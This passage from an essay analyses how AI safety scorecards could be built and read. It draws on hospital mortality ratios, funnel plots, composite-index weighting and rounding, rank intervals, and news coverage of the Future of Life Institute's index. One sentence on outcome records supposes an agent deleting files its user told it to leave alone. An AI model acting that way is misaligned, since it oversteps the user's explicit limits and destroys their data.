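Some critics think that hospital-wide death rates would be a poor measure of care even with better adjustment. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, argue that too few hospital deaths are preventable for the rates to reflect quality. They cite a Harvard study in which 0.25% of admissions ended in an avoidable death. If about 5% of patients die in hospital, only one death in 20 is avoidable. A hospital with twice the usual number of avoidable deaths would then have a mortality ratio of only 105, where 100 means as many deaths as expected. Ratios across UK hospitals varied by about 60%, so most of that variation must have come from something other than avoidable deaths.

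Lilford and Pronovost also point out that a hospital that does well on one standard of care often does badly on another, so a single number for the whole institution measures little. A bad ratio stigmatises staff without showing them what to fix. They would rather count errors in care directly, such as failures to give clot-preventing drugs before hip replacements, because the remedy is then obvious and even good hospitals can improve.

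The main reply came from Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), three researchers at Imperial College London whose unit developed the English ratio and was funded mainly by a company that publishes the ratios. In *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, they defend the ratio as a screening tool to be used with other measures. Their best case is Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust with a ratio of 127 for 2005/06. The national regulator, relying largely on what hospitals reported about themselves, rated the trust "good" or "fair" in the next two years. The trust put much of its effort into finding out whether poor record-keeping explained its ratio. An investigation in 2008 then found that poor care had caused unnecessary deaths.

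Lilford and Pronovost argue that investigators might have found equally bad care at other hospitals if they had looked as hard, and that an investigation is itself a punishment. They do not claim that the trust was blameless. Finding out whether care was as bad elsewhere would take equally thorough investigations of hospitals with ordinary ratios. The Mid Staffordshire case does show that outcome data can raise an alarm when self-reported evidence does not, which is a good reason to want outcome records for AI alongside practice scorecards.

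An improving ratio can also mislead. The same trust's ratio fell steadily from a peak of 138 in early 2006, while its crude death rate rose slightly until early 2008. The ratio fell because expected deaths went up, and Bottle and colleagues attribute part of that increase to changes in how the trust recorded illness. A publisher should therefore show observed and expected numbers separately. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, used this approach to investigate another English trust, whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year.

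Later research on hospital-wide ratios has tended to support the critics. A study described in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Key measure of hospital quality does not give accurate indication* concluded that these ratios are a poor indicator of avoidable deaths and that nobody should use them to benchmark care. But Lilford and Pronovost make an exception for operations that depend heavily on technical skill, including heart surgery. Normand and Shahian report some support for this exception from US veterans' hospitals, where visitors saw differences in surgical care that matched the adjusted results.

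An AI outcome record would work best for harms that resemble deaths in heart surgery. If an agent deletes files that its user told it to leave alone, the system is almost certainly at fault. Losses to fraud among a chatbot's users are more like deaths in a general hospital, because most would have happened without the chatbot. Even if the developer prevented many of the losses its chatbot contributed to, the total would barely change.

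### Funnel plots

Scorecard makers also need a rule for deciding when a ratio is far enough from average to matter. The federal agency flagged any hospital whose death rate was more than 1.645 standard errors above the expected rate. About 5% of average hospitals will exceed that limit by chance, so 1,000 average hospitals would produce about 50 false alarms.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out an alternative in a 2005 paper on funnel plots. Each institution is a dot, with its ratio on the vertical axis and its expected number of events on the horizontal axis. Curved lines show how far an average institution could stray by chance. If events are independent, the lines are at roughly:

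1 ± z ÷ √E

where E is the expected number of events, and z is 1.96 for limits that contain 95% of average institutions and 3.09 for limits that contain 99.8%. The lines start far apart and close in as E grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

In the invented example, the 99.8% limits are 0.90 to 1.10 for A and 0.83 to 1.17 for B. A's ratio is just inside its limits, while B's, at 1.27, is clearly outside. If both developers had a hundredth of the use, B would expect about three harms and its upper limit would be 2.7, so a ratio of 1.27 would be unremarkable.

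The Massachusetts hospital with 15 deaths and a ratio of 1.9 had about eight expected deaths. It falls outside the 95% limits but inside the 99.8% limits. Among 13 average hospitals, at least one would be above the upper 95% limit about 28% of the time, so this result justifies a closer look but little more. Two other Massachusetts hospitals had no deaths and would have come top of a league table, but they had done only 26 and 80 operations. Normand and Shahian calculate that hospitals of those sizes with an average death rate would have a 56% and a 17% chance, respectively, of having no deaths.

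Large institutions create the opposite problem because their limits are so narrow. Only 0.2% of average hospitals should fall outside the 99.8% limits, but Bottle and colleagues report that 59 of 149 English hospitals (40%) did so in 2008–09. The differences were too large to be chance, but the plot didn't show whether they came from the quality of care or from flaws in the adjustment. Almost all AI developers with hundreds of millions of users would fall outside limits this narrow.

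Analysts can widen the limits to allow for variation that the model doesn't explain. As REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* explains, the lines then stop closing in and become nearly parallel for large institutions. In a simple version, the limits are:

1 ± z × √(1 ÷ E + τ²)

where τ is the typical size of the unexplained variation. If τ is 0.1, or 10%, B's upper limit rises from 1.17 to 1.35, and B is no longer an outlier. This protects developers from unfair accusations, but if the variation comes from real differences in safety, it also hides some of the developers that deserve attention.

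### The data that an AI version would need

Adjusting AI incident rates would take at least five kinds of information, and no single organisation holds it all.

| Information | Why it affects risk | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Children, experts and criminals face or create different dangers | The developer for its own apps, and other companies for products they build on its models |
| Tasks | A wrong dose can do more harm than a bad poem | The developer's logs, unless a contract stops it from keeping or reading them |
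| Autonomy | A system that takes many steps without approval has more chances to do damage | Whoever runs the agent software, often a business customer |
| Tool access | An agent can misuse only what it can reach, such as email, payments or servers | Mainly the customer that grants the access |
| Open or hosted weights | People can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded | The release terms are public, but nobody has full records of how people use downloaded models |

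Users' intentions are the hardest item to measure, since people who plan to misuse a system rarely say so. An analyst could infer intentions from the wording of requests, but a developer with better monitoring will recognise more bad intentions, so its users will look more dangerous and its expected harms will rise. This is the recording problem again, and the detection bias in incident counts makes it worse.

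An independent body could ask each developer for the number of sessions and harms in each agreed category, then check a sample, so developers would not have to hand over conversations. But three types of user, ten types of task, three levels of autonomy, four levels of tool access and two kinds of release would make 720 combinations. The two invented developers had 1,240 harms in total, an average of fewer than two per combination. A regression model like New York's would be more practical, because it estimates a weight for each factor instead of a separate rate for each combination.

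For open-weight models, analysts would have to guess even the number of sessions. They could compare hosted versions of these models with other hosted models, but the result would not apply to copies that people run themselves.

### Differences that the developer chose

Even with perfect data, analysts would still have to decide what to adjust for. Bottle and colleagues say that they should not adjust for the operation performed to the extent that it reflects the surgeon's choice, because choosing well is part of good care. They also point out that repeat operations are riskier than first ones, but if a patient needs a second operation because the first went badly, adjusting for the extra risk excuses the original mistake. Similarly, a patient who arrives with pneumonia was already at higher risk, but one who catches it after surgery may have had poor care.

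A reasonable rule is to adjust for the tasks users bring but not for the developer's decisions. If customers come to A because they need agents to manage their servers, the adjustment should allow for A's harder work. If A switches people to an agent when they only asked a question, the additional harms are A's responsibility and should stay in its rate. The invented figures are the same in both cases, so an analyst who adjusted for session type without knowing why A had so many agent sessions might excuse a dangerous design decision.

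Adjusting for user characteristics sometimes needs the same caution. Normand and Shahian accept adjusting for sex in heart surgery, because women tend to have smaller blood vessels, which are harder to operate on. They warn against adjusting for race or ethnicity in ways that could hide poor care, for example at hospitals that lack translators. By the same reasoning, if a model's safeguards work worse in Swahili than in English, adjusting for language would attribute the model's failing to its users.

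Customers and developers often decide a system's autonomy and tool access together, with the customer asking for a powerful agent and the developer setting its defaults and limits. A publisher could report two figures, one adjusted only for users and tasks and one also adjusted for autonomy and tools. If a developer looks much better on the second figure, and its customers did not insist on the autonomy and tool settings, then its choices about what its systems may do probably account for much of the harm its systems cause.

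If a government wants to know how much harm each developer's decisions lead to, a scorecard should not make allowances for open weights, because releasing them is one of those decisions. A comparison among open-weight models is more useful to a company that has already decided to run a model on its own machines. The choice of comparison group can change a grade. In *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality*, a hospital with a death rate of 5.29% got a D when its patients were compared with similar patients at well-resourced hospitals and a C when they were compared with similar patients at typical ones.

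## Turning many indicators into one grade or rank

Most scorecards cover many subjects but publish a single grade or rank. To combine several indicators into one number, called a composite score, a publisher has to put them on a common scale, weight them, choose how to combine them and decide where one grade ends and the next begins. Any of these choices can change the order of the companies even if the evidence stays the same.

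The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers these choices in detail. It deals with rankings of countries, but rankings of companies raise the same problems. The OECD defends its own composites by arguing that one index is much easier to interpret than finding a common trend across many separate indicators. It also warns that readers often misinterpret such an index when they cannot see how it was built.

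### Putting indicators on one scale

Nobody can average a cost in dollars with a failure rate in per cent until both are on the same scale. Two common conversions are:

min-max score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

z-score = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

Some scoring methods depend on which other companies are included, so a company's score can fall because a competitor improved. Measuring each company's distance from a fixed reference, as SaferAI did with its ideal framework, avoids this.

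The conversion can matter a lot when values are far apart. FAR.AI's jailbreak costs were $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for each of the two best models. If the last figure is treated as exactly $14,200, the min-max method gives Grok 0, Gemini 1.6 and the two best models 100. If the publisher first takes logarithms, so that each doubling of the cost counts equally, Gemini gets 28. Either score could be right, because Gemini costs nearly five times as much to break as Grok, but $278 would deter very few attackers.

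Letter grades also have to be converted to numbers. The Future of Life Institute gives an F 0 points and a D- 0.7, while every other step on its scale adds 0.3 or 0.4. Raising a company from F to D- therefore adds as much to its score as raising it two steps from C to B-. This affects the lower half of the July 2026 index most, because 18 of the 54 domain grades were Fs.

### Choosing the weights

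The institute's overall score gives each of its six domains the same weight, although the domains have different numbers of indicators. Information sharing has ten and existential safety has four, so an indicator accounts for an average of 1.7% of the overall score in the first domain and 4.2% in the second. If all 37 indicators counted equally, information sharing would make up 27% of the score instead of 17%.

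Readers can test how much the weights matter by changing them. Anthropic led five of the six domains in July, and OpenAI led the other, risk assessment. Anthropic would therefore stay first unless risk assessment had nearly all the weight. Meta's fourth place is less secure, because Meta got a D- for current harms and Alibaba Cloud got a C-. Going by the published letter grades, Alibaba would overtake Meta if current harms had more than about 39% of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school might reasonably give current harms that much weight.

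SaferAI's ranking of frameworks is more sensitive to weighting. Stelling and colleagues gave their four dimensions equal weight, and Anthropic led OpenAI by 34% to 33%. Anthropic led largely because of governance, where it scored 49% and OpenAI scored 35%. If governance had less than about 19% of the weight, instead of 25%, OpenAI would come first.

Publishers can also take their weights from statistical analysis, opinion surveys or experts, who might each divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. Another method that the OECD covers, "benefit of the doubt", gives each company the weights that suit it best, so a low score is hard to attribute to the weighting. Mistral would do badly under any weights, because its letter grade was the lowest, or equal lowest, in all six domains.

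### How an average can hide a failure

In an ordinary average, a high score in one domain makes up for a low one in another. For example, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and D+ for existential safety average to a C+. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* calls this effect compensability and advises publishers to consider whether to allow it.

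It sometimes makes sense to let a strong score on one indicator make up for a weak score on another. On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues counted only the better of two approaches, so a company could get full marks for rigorous evaluations whether its own staff or outsiders did them. Openness and control of dangerous systems are not substitutes in this way, because a company that can't control a system doesn't make it safe by describing the problem candidly.

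A geometric mean allows less compensation. Instead of adding n scores and dividing by n, it multiplies them and takes the nth root:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × ... × xₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose one developer scores 2.0 in each of two domains, and another scores 3.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Both have an ordinary average of 2.0, but the geometric mean is 2.0 for the first and about 1.05 for the second.

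Under a minimum standard, a company passes only if it reaches a set level in every domain, so high grades in some domains cannot make up for falling short in another. The table applies all three methods to the domain letter grades from July 2026.

| Company | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | D |
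| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | F |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | F |

The geometric mean barely changes the results for the top three, because none of them had an F. The other six all end up with zero, because each got an F for existential safety and an F counts as zero. That is too crude, since it hides the difference between Meta, which had no other F, and Mistral, which had five. A publisher could avoid this by multiplying the unrounded domain scores, which are probably above zero in most cases, or by giving an F a small positive value. But then the ranking would depend heavily on how small that value was.

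If passing required at least a D in every domain, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass, and no company would if it required a C. A rule like this suits dangers that good performance in other domains can't offset. But it depends on the lowest of several uncertain scores, which tends to be too low. If a company deserves exactly 2.0 in all six domains, and each domain score has a typical random error of 0.375 points, its lowest score will average about 1.5. Its worst grade will therefore often be a D+, even though it has no real weakness in any domain.

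A milder rule would cap the overall grade at one full letter above the worst domain. In July this would have changed only Meta's grade, from D+ to D.

### From scores to letters

The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score, which it converts to a letter. The next table compares the published letters with those that rounding to the nearest grade would have given.

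| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Published letter, July 2026 | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
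| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute appears to round down. It describes the point values as grade boundaries, and rounding down reproduces all 24 overall grades in its July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions. In July 2025, for example, it gave Google DeepMind a C- for a score of 1.76 and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, an F for 0.62. Rounding to the nearest grade would have produced one F in July 2026 instead of three. It would also have given Anthropic a B-, raising the highest grade from a C+.

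Rounding down is harsher on an average of letter grades than on an exam mark, where a pupil either reaches the pass mark or doesn't. If six of seven reviewers gave a company a B- and the seventh a C+, the average would be 2.64 and the company would get a C+, which only one reviewer chose. Similarly, a company can get an overall F even if most reviewers didn't give it one. xAI's average of 0.65 was rounded down to an F, although it is much closer to the value of a D- than to zero.

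OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by only 0.03 points, to just below the boundary at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its grade stayed at C. The Future of Life Institute's full July report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its tables and a C+ in its text.

OpenAI's domain grades also changed more than its total, which held steady. Between the July index and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), OpenAI fell from B to C+ in risk assessment and by one step each in governance and information sharing. It rose by one step each in current harms and existential safety. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score is a poor guide to what had changed at the company.

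The domain letters also seem to be rounded down, which would explain why averaging them gives every company a lower total than its official one. Averaging the letters also puts Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, by 0.68 to 0.57, although Z.ai leads by 0.88 to 0.87 in the official scores. The two companies have the same letters in every domain except governance, where Alibaba got a D- and Z.ai an F. An F can stand for any domain score from 0 to just under 0.7, so counting it as zero probably lowers Z.ai's total more than rounding lowers Alibaba's. Recalculating the index from the published letters is likely to produce errors of this size.

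### How much one reviewer can change

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, and each reviewer's grade counts equally within a domain. So if one reviewer changes one grade:

change in overall score = change in grade points ÷ (6 × number of reviewers in that domain)

Not all seven reviewers graded every domain in July, and the institute doesn't say how many graded each. One reviewer who raised a company's grade in a domain by a full letter (1.0 points) would add 0.024 to its overall score if all seven graded that domain, or 0.056 if only three did.

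These numbers are small, but some of the gaps in the index are smaller. If four reviewers graded governance and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C, its total would have risen by 0.7 ÷ 24, or 0.029, enough to restore its C+. Z.ai leads Alibaba by about 0.01, so one reviewer grading Alibaba one step higher in one domain could have reversed their order.

A change of reviewers can have a larger effect, because each may grade several domains. The Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers in December. By July two had left and one had joined, which made seven. Suppose one of the seven grades every domain, and the institute replaces them with someone who grades OpenAI half a letter lower in each. OpenAI's score would fall by 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.07, more than twice its actual fall. The institute had also added two indicators to the current harms domain. The change in OpenAI's grade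 from C+ to C is therefore almost no evidence that its practices got worse.

### Rank intervals

A rank looks exact even when the scores behind it are uncertain. A rank interval is the range of places an institution could plausibly occupy, given the uncertainty of all the scores. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's *League tables and their limitations* showed how to calculate one by simulation. A computer draws a plausible value for each institution's true score, then ranks the institutions on those values. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of an institution's ranks form its interval.

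Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used 5,000 simulated sets of rates to test how certain a ranking of Scotland's health boards by teenage conception rate would be. The intervals around the ranks were so wide that only a few conclusions were safe: one board belonged in the lower quarter, two more in the lower half, and four in the top half. They also used a model that pulls extreme rates towards the average. This usually makes the estimates more accurate, but it made the ranks even less certain because it moved the boards' rates closer together.

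Goldstein and Spiegelhalter found a similar result for schools. They used an analysis of A-level results for 21,654 students at 325 British schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier results. From a random sample of 75 of these institutions, they estimated that about two thirds of all possible pairs could not be told apart. In a smaller set of unadjusted results from one local authority, they could separate a few schools by their two-year average but none by their change from one year to the next. Change is harder to measure because both years' scores contain errors.

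An AI scorecard graded by experts has no patients or pupils to count, so its uncertainty comes partly from the choice of experts. Without the individual grades, outsiders can only illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose that four reviewers grade each domain, that their grades for a company typically vary by 0.75 points, and that their errors are independent. The standard error of an overall score, which is its typical error, is then:

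0.75 ÷ √(6 × 4) ≈ 0.153

Two companies' scores would have to differ by this much for a conventional test to separate them:

1.96 × √2 × 0.153 ≈ 0.42

Readers can quickly estimate a company's rank interval by counting the companies that score at least 0.42 higher, which must rank above it, and those that score at least 0.42 lower, which must rank below it. The last column of the table gives each company's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other company truly deserves a higher score.

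| Company | Score | Published rank | Rough rank interval | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1–2 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 1–3 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2–3 | 2.9 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 5–8 | 5.6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 5–8 | 5.7 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 5–9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 5–9 | 8.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 7–9 | 8.7 |

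On these assumptions, the division into a top three, Meta and a bottom five is fairly secure, but the order within the bottom five is not. Mistral is probably among the worst three, though it may not be the worst. Since December, xAI's score has fallen by 0.52 points and DeepSeek's by 0.55, which are large enough drops to be convincing. Meta's score has risen by 0.22, which could be due to chance.

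The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of 0.75. If reviewers' grades typically varied by only 0.4 points, a gap of 0.23 would be enough to tell two companies apart, and the top three would be clearly separated. The assumption that grading errors are independent is also doubtful. A reviewer who is equally harsh on everyone lowers all the scores without changing the order, which makes the ranking more reliable than the table suggests. But if a reviewer admires one company and favours it in every domain, the errors add up. The institute could settle much of this by publishing the individual grades without reviewers' names.

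Expected ranks are useful because they stay close together when the evidence can't distinguish between those being ranked. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* calculates them for 13 fertility clinics. The clinics ranked seventh, eighth and ninth by pregnancy rate had expected ranks of 8.1, 8.5 and 8.7, so a patient choosing among those three could reasonably ignore the ranking.

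Other medical rankings have been just as unstable. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* followed nine units for six years, and their ranks changed substantially from year to year. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable" as summaries of performance, though they thought further analysis could still identify the few clinics that deserved a review. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter similarly accepted rankings for finding institutions at the extremes that might need a closer look, but not as final judgements.

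### When scorecards disagree

Rank intervals show how much a result might vary if the same publisher repeated the exercise. They can't explain why two publishers reach different results, since the publishers may be measuring different things.

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record also disagree with each other. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) divides this disagreement into three parts. Raters may cover different subjects (scope), assess the same subject with different indicators (measurement) or attach different importance to each subject (weight). Hospital ratings disagree for similar reasons. Austin and colleagues (2015) found that national rating systems in the United States often disagreed about which hospitals were best, and that each had its own focus and methods.

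The same three categories help explain why SaferAI gave Meta and Google DeepMind 21% and 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. Different weights alone can't account for this. Google DeepMind led on only one of SaferAI's four dimensions, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. Even if that dimension had all the weight, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 7 percentage points, compared with 15 in AI Lab Watch's scores. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from scope or measurement, which fits Stelling and colleagues' explanation.

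The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta overall. Its safety frameworks domain is more directly comparable with SaferAI's ratings because it uses SaferAI's indicators. In that domain, Google DeepMind got a C in July and Meta got a C-. The reviewers chose their own weights and saw newer versions of the frameworks, and either could explain why the order differs from SaferAI's.

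The difference in order could also be scoring error. A few borderline scores could reverse SaferAI's order, and the institute's two letter grades could come from almost equal domain scores. The two scorecards differ very little on frameworks, because both place the companies close together. Ranking the companies made a small difference look like a contradiction.

More reviewers and clearer criteria would reduce error, but they wouldn't settle a disagreement over what to measure. Two publishers could find out which kind of disagreement they have by exchanging evidence and scoring the same companies on each other's criteria. Any remaining differences would probably come from judgement or error, while matching scores would show that the publishers had disagreed about what a safety scorecard should cover. Readers would then have to choose the scorecard that fits their question. Averaging the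 two wouldn't help. SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's scores average 20% for Google DeepMind and 13% for Meta, but these averages measure neither the strength of the companies' commitments nor the whole of their safety work.

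## How the press reports the grades

Most people who learn of an AI company's safety grade probably learn of it from a news story, so a careless headline can mislead many of them even when the grade was carefully prepared. Nobody appears to have published a study of how journalists cover AI scorecards. A small sample of news stories can show some mistakes and where they came from, but not how common they are.

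Six of the fourteen reports below cover the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, and eight cover the July 2026 edition. Several outlets ran the same story, so there are only eleven distinct texts. The selection is not random, and it omits the New York Times and the Financial Times, which the institute lists among the outlets that covered the December edition. Another reader might code a few of the reports differently.

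### Rank, level or change

Most of the December reports led with the low grades. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) opened with the finding that practices were "far short of emerging global standards", and gave no grades or ranks. Mousicos (2025), in *Top AI Companies Are Falling Short on Safety*, and Greenberg, in *World's Leading AI Firms Falling Behind Global Safety Standards*, led with the same point. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* did too, and Fortune republished it under a new headline as Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*. The Independent's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study* led with the low grades in its text but not in its headline.

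In July, the news agency AFP opened its story by reporting that Anthropic had scored highest but the industry was failing. The Indian broadcaster NDTV ran the full story, as did eNCA in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. La Nación ran a shorter version in Spanish, *Industria global de la IA no cumple con estándares de seguridad*, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* used parts of AFP's story. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasted Anthropic's first place with its military work. eWeek led with the industry's poor grades. Axios led with the safety pledges that companies had weakened, as did the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), whose title means roughly "AI companies are absorbed in development while safety retreats".

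In the table, "yes" for method means the news report explains both who graded the companies and what evidence they used. "Partly" means it gives less detail, such as only the number of indicators.

| Report | Edition | Subject of the grades, as described | Leads on | Method | Survey non-response | Company reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | December | Safety practices | Level | Partly | No | Google DeepMind, xAI |
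| The Independent | December | Harm (headline), risk management (text) | Rank (headline), level (text) | Partly | No | OpenAI, Google |
| Tech Brew | December | "AI responsibility" | Level | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kulp | December | Existential safety (headline), "AI responsibility" (text) | Level | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mousicos | December | Safety protocols | Level | Partly | No | No |
| Greenberg | December | "Overall safety" of companies | Level | Yes | No | No |
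| NDTV | July | Efforts in six categories | Rank and level | Yes | Yes | Mistral |
| eNCA | July | Efforts in six categories | Rank and level | Yes | Yes | Mistral |
| La Nación | July | Efforts in six categories | Rank and level | Partly | No | No |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | July | Efforts in six categories | Rank and level | Yes | No | Mistral |
| Krishan | July | Which company is "safest" | Rank | Partly | No | No |
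| eWeek | July | Company governance, not products | Level | Yes | No | No |
| Axios | July | Safety commitments and practices | Weakened pledges | Yes | Yes | Mistral |
| 민 | July | Safety management | Weakened pledges | Partly | No | No |

Eight of the fourteen press reports explain the method reasonably well. None mentions that a different panel might have given different grades, or that some of the scores are too close to distinguish. Only five mention that some companies did not answer the survey, although this helps to explain the low grades of several of them.

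Six reports include a company's reply, and some replies are much more useful than others. In December, xAI sent The Philadelphia Inquirer what seemed to be an automated message: "Legacy media lies." Mistral had a real objection in July, but AFP reported only that the company considered the framework unsuited to its approach, which was too little for readers to judge whether the objection excuses an F. Axios gave readers enough to judge by including Mistral's argument that businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy its open-weight models and can add the safety controls they need.

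### Reporters' own mistakes

AFP's story placed DeepSeek fifth, Alibaba Cloud sixth and Z.ai eighth, but in the institute's table Z.ai is fifth and DeepSeek eighth. An attentive editor could have caught this, because the story had earlier put DeepSeek just behind xAI, which it correctly ranked seventh. This was a reporting error, although DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores are close enough that other reviewers might have reversed their order.

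NDTV and eNCA published the mistake unchanged. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East copied the wrong order at the end of an article that had already ranked all nine companies correctly and given DeepSeek's score as 0.47. The article also includes a score of 2.54 for OpenAI's risk assessment, which isn't in AFP's story, so its writer had evidently seen more detailed figures. La Nación avoided the error because its shorter version left the order out.

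AFP also reported that all nine companies were failing to combat existential threats. Six got an F for existential safety, but the top three got a D or D+. The reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate", so "failing" is a defensible paraphrase. In a story about letter grades, though, many readers will take it to mean an F, and the institute itself uses "failing grades" in that sense.

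The Independent's headline was further from the evidence. The paper announced the "most harmful" AI, but its article never names one, and the index could not have identified it because none of the December edition's seven indicators for current harms counted harm that had happened. Four were sets of test results, and the others covered watermarking, privacy and whether users could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. xAI got the lowest grade for current harms, an F, but a reader who went by the overall ranking would have picked Alibaba Cloud, which came last overall and got a D+ for current harms.

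The Independent's text is mostly accurate, but it states that Chinese companies got the lowest overall grades when only Alibaba did. DeepSeek and Z.ai both got a D, the same as xAI and Meta, and Z.ai's score was slightly higher than Meta's.

Fortune's version of the Tech Brew story shows that a new headline can mislead even when the text stays the same. Tech Brew's headline referred to "poor marks" on a "report card". Fortune's called the scorecard "an existential safety index" on which Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible. All three got an F for existential safety, but that was one of six domains, and each got a D overall.

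Krishan's article overstates Anthropic's ranking. It opens by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", according to independent experts. The experts had ranked it first of nine companies for its practices and given it a C+, which the article reports two paragraphs later.

### A graphic that outlived its grades

In January 2026, Social Media Today reposted an infographic from Visual Capitalist, a publisher of charts, showing the institute's grades, and called it a "timely overview" after revelations that xAI's Grok was producing illicit content. The grades were almost certainly from the July 2025 edition, which was one edition out of date.

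The original appears to be *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report*, published on Voronoi, Visual Capitalist's platform for charts. Its text reports failing grades for Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, which matches the July 2025 edition, where the Future of Life Institute gave both an F. Both got a D in December, by which time Zhipu was called Z.ai. *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an account of the same findings in the Croatian magazine Mreža, also reports a C for OpenAI. OpenAI got a C in July 2025 and a C+ in December.

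The explanation was also out of date, which might matter more than a small difference in grades. Voronoi praised Anthropic for not training on user data. By December, Greenberg reported, Anthropic had lost credit for moving towards training on users' interactions by default. Someone who saw the graphic in January and chose Claude for privacy would have relied on a policy that Anthropic had already changed.

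Each retelling also moved further from what the reviewers had graded. Social Media Today called the index a review of popular AI tools and said existential safety meant whether anyone monitors a project for "unexpected evolutions in programming". The domain actually covers a company's strategy for controlling highly advanced AI, its internal monitoring and its support for safety research. In *Visualized*, Axonyx.ai credited the ratings to the Visual Capitalist article and listed as a criterion robustness, which is not one of the six domains.

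### Misreadings that the publisher invited

Reporters on a deadline often work from a summary, so some errors begin there. The Future of Life Institute wrote of existential safety, in its two-page summary and on its website, that "No company exceeds C-". This is literally true, because the highest grade was a D+, but most readers will infer that at least one company got a C-. Krishan repeated the sentence almost word for word. eWeek avoided the problem by listing the grades.

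The institute also encourages readers to make too much of ranks. Its first two findings in July were that the top three companies "stay on top" and that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Five of the eight July reports mentioned xAI's fall in rank. None mentioned that only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth in December, so Meta needed very little improvement to pass the two companies above it. The attention to xAI's fall was better justified, because its score had nearly halved.

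According to the institute's website, Mistral "scored dead last on safety". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East softened this to "scored last on safety". Mistral was last by a narrow margin on an index of company practices, but both versions present the result as a statement about safety in general. The institute also pointed out that the three failing companies came from the United States, China and Europe, and Axios repeated this. That pattern depends on the institute rounding scores down.

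A fourth example comes from December. According to the title of the institute's press release, by Cumming, company practices fell short of public commitments. The corresponding finding on the institute's website was that practices fell short of emerging global standards, such as the EU's code of practice, despite the companies' commitments. These claims differ because a company can keep all its promises and still fall short of a stricter standard. Greenberg's opening sentence includes both claims, describing many companies as "failing to meet their own safety guidelines" as well as falling short of the standards. She may have had other grounds for the claim about companies' own guidelines, but the press release would have been enough to suggest it.

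The publisher's emphasis might also explain why rank was more prominent in July. Five of the eight July reports put rank in the headline or opening, compared with one of the six in December. This is weak evidence, since three of those five used AFP's text and the institute's first finding in December was also about the gap between the leaders and the rest. The institute has emphasised rank before, announcing its July 2025 results in a press release titled *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

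### Coverage that got it right

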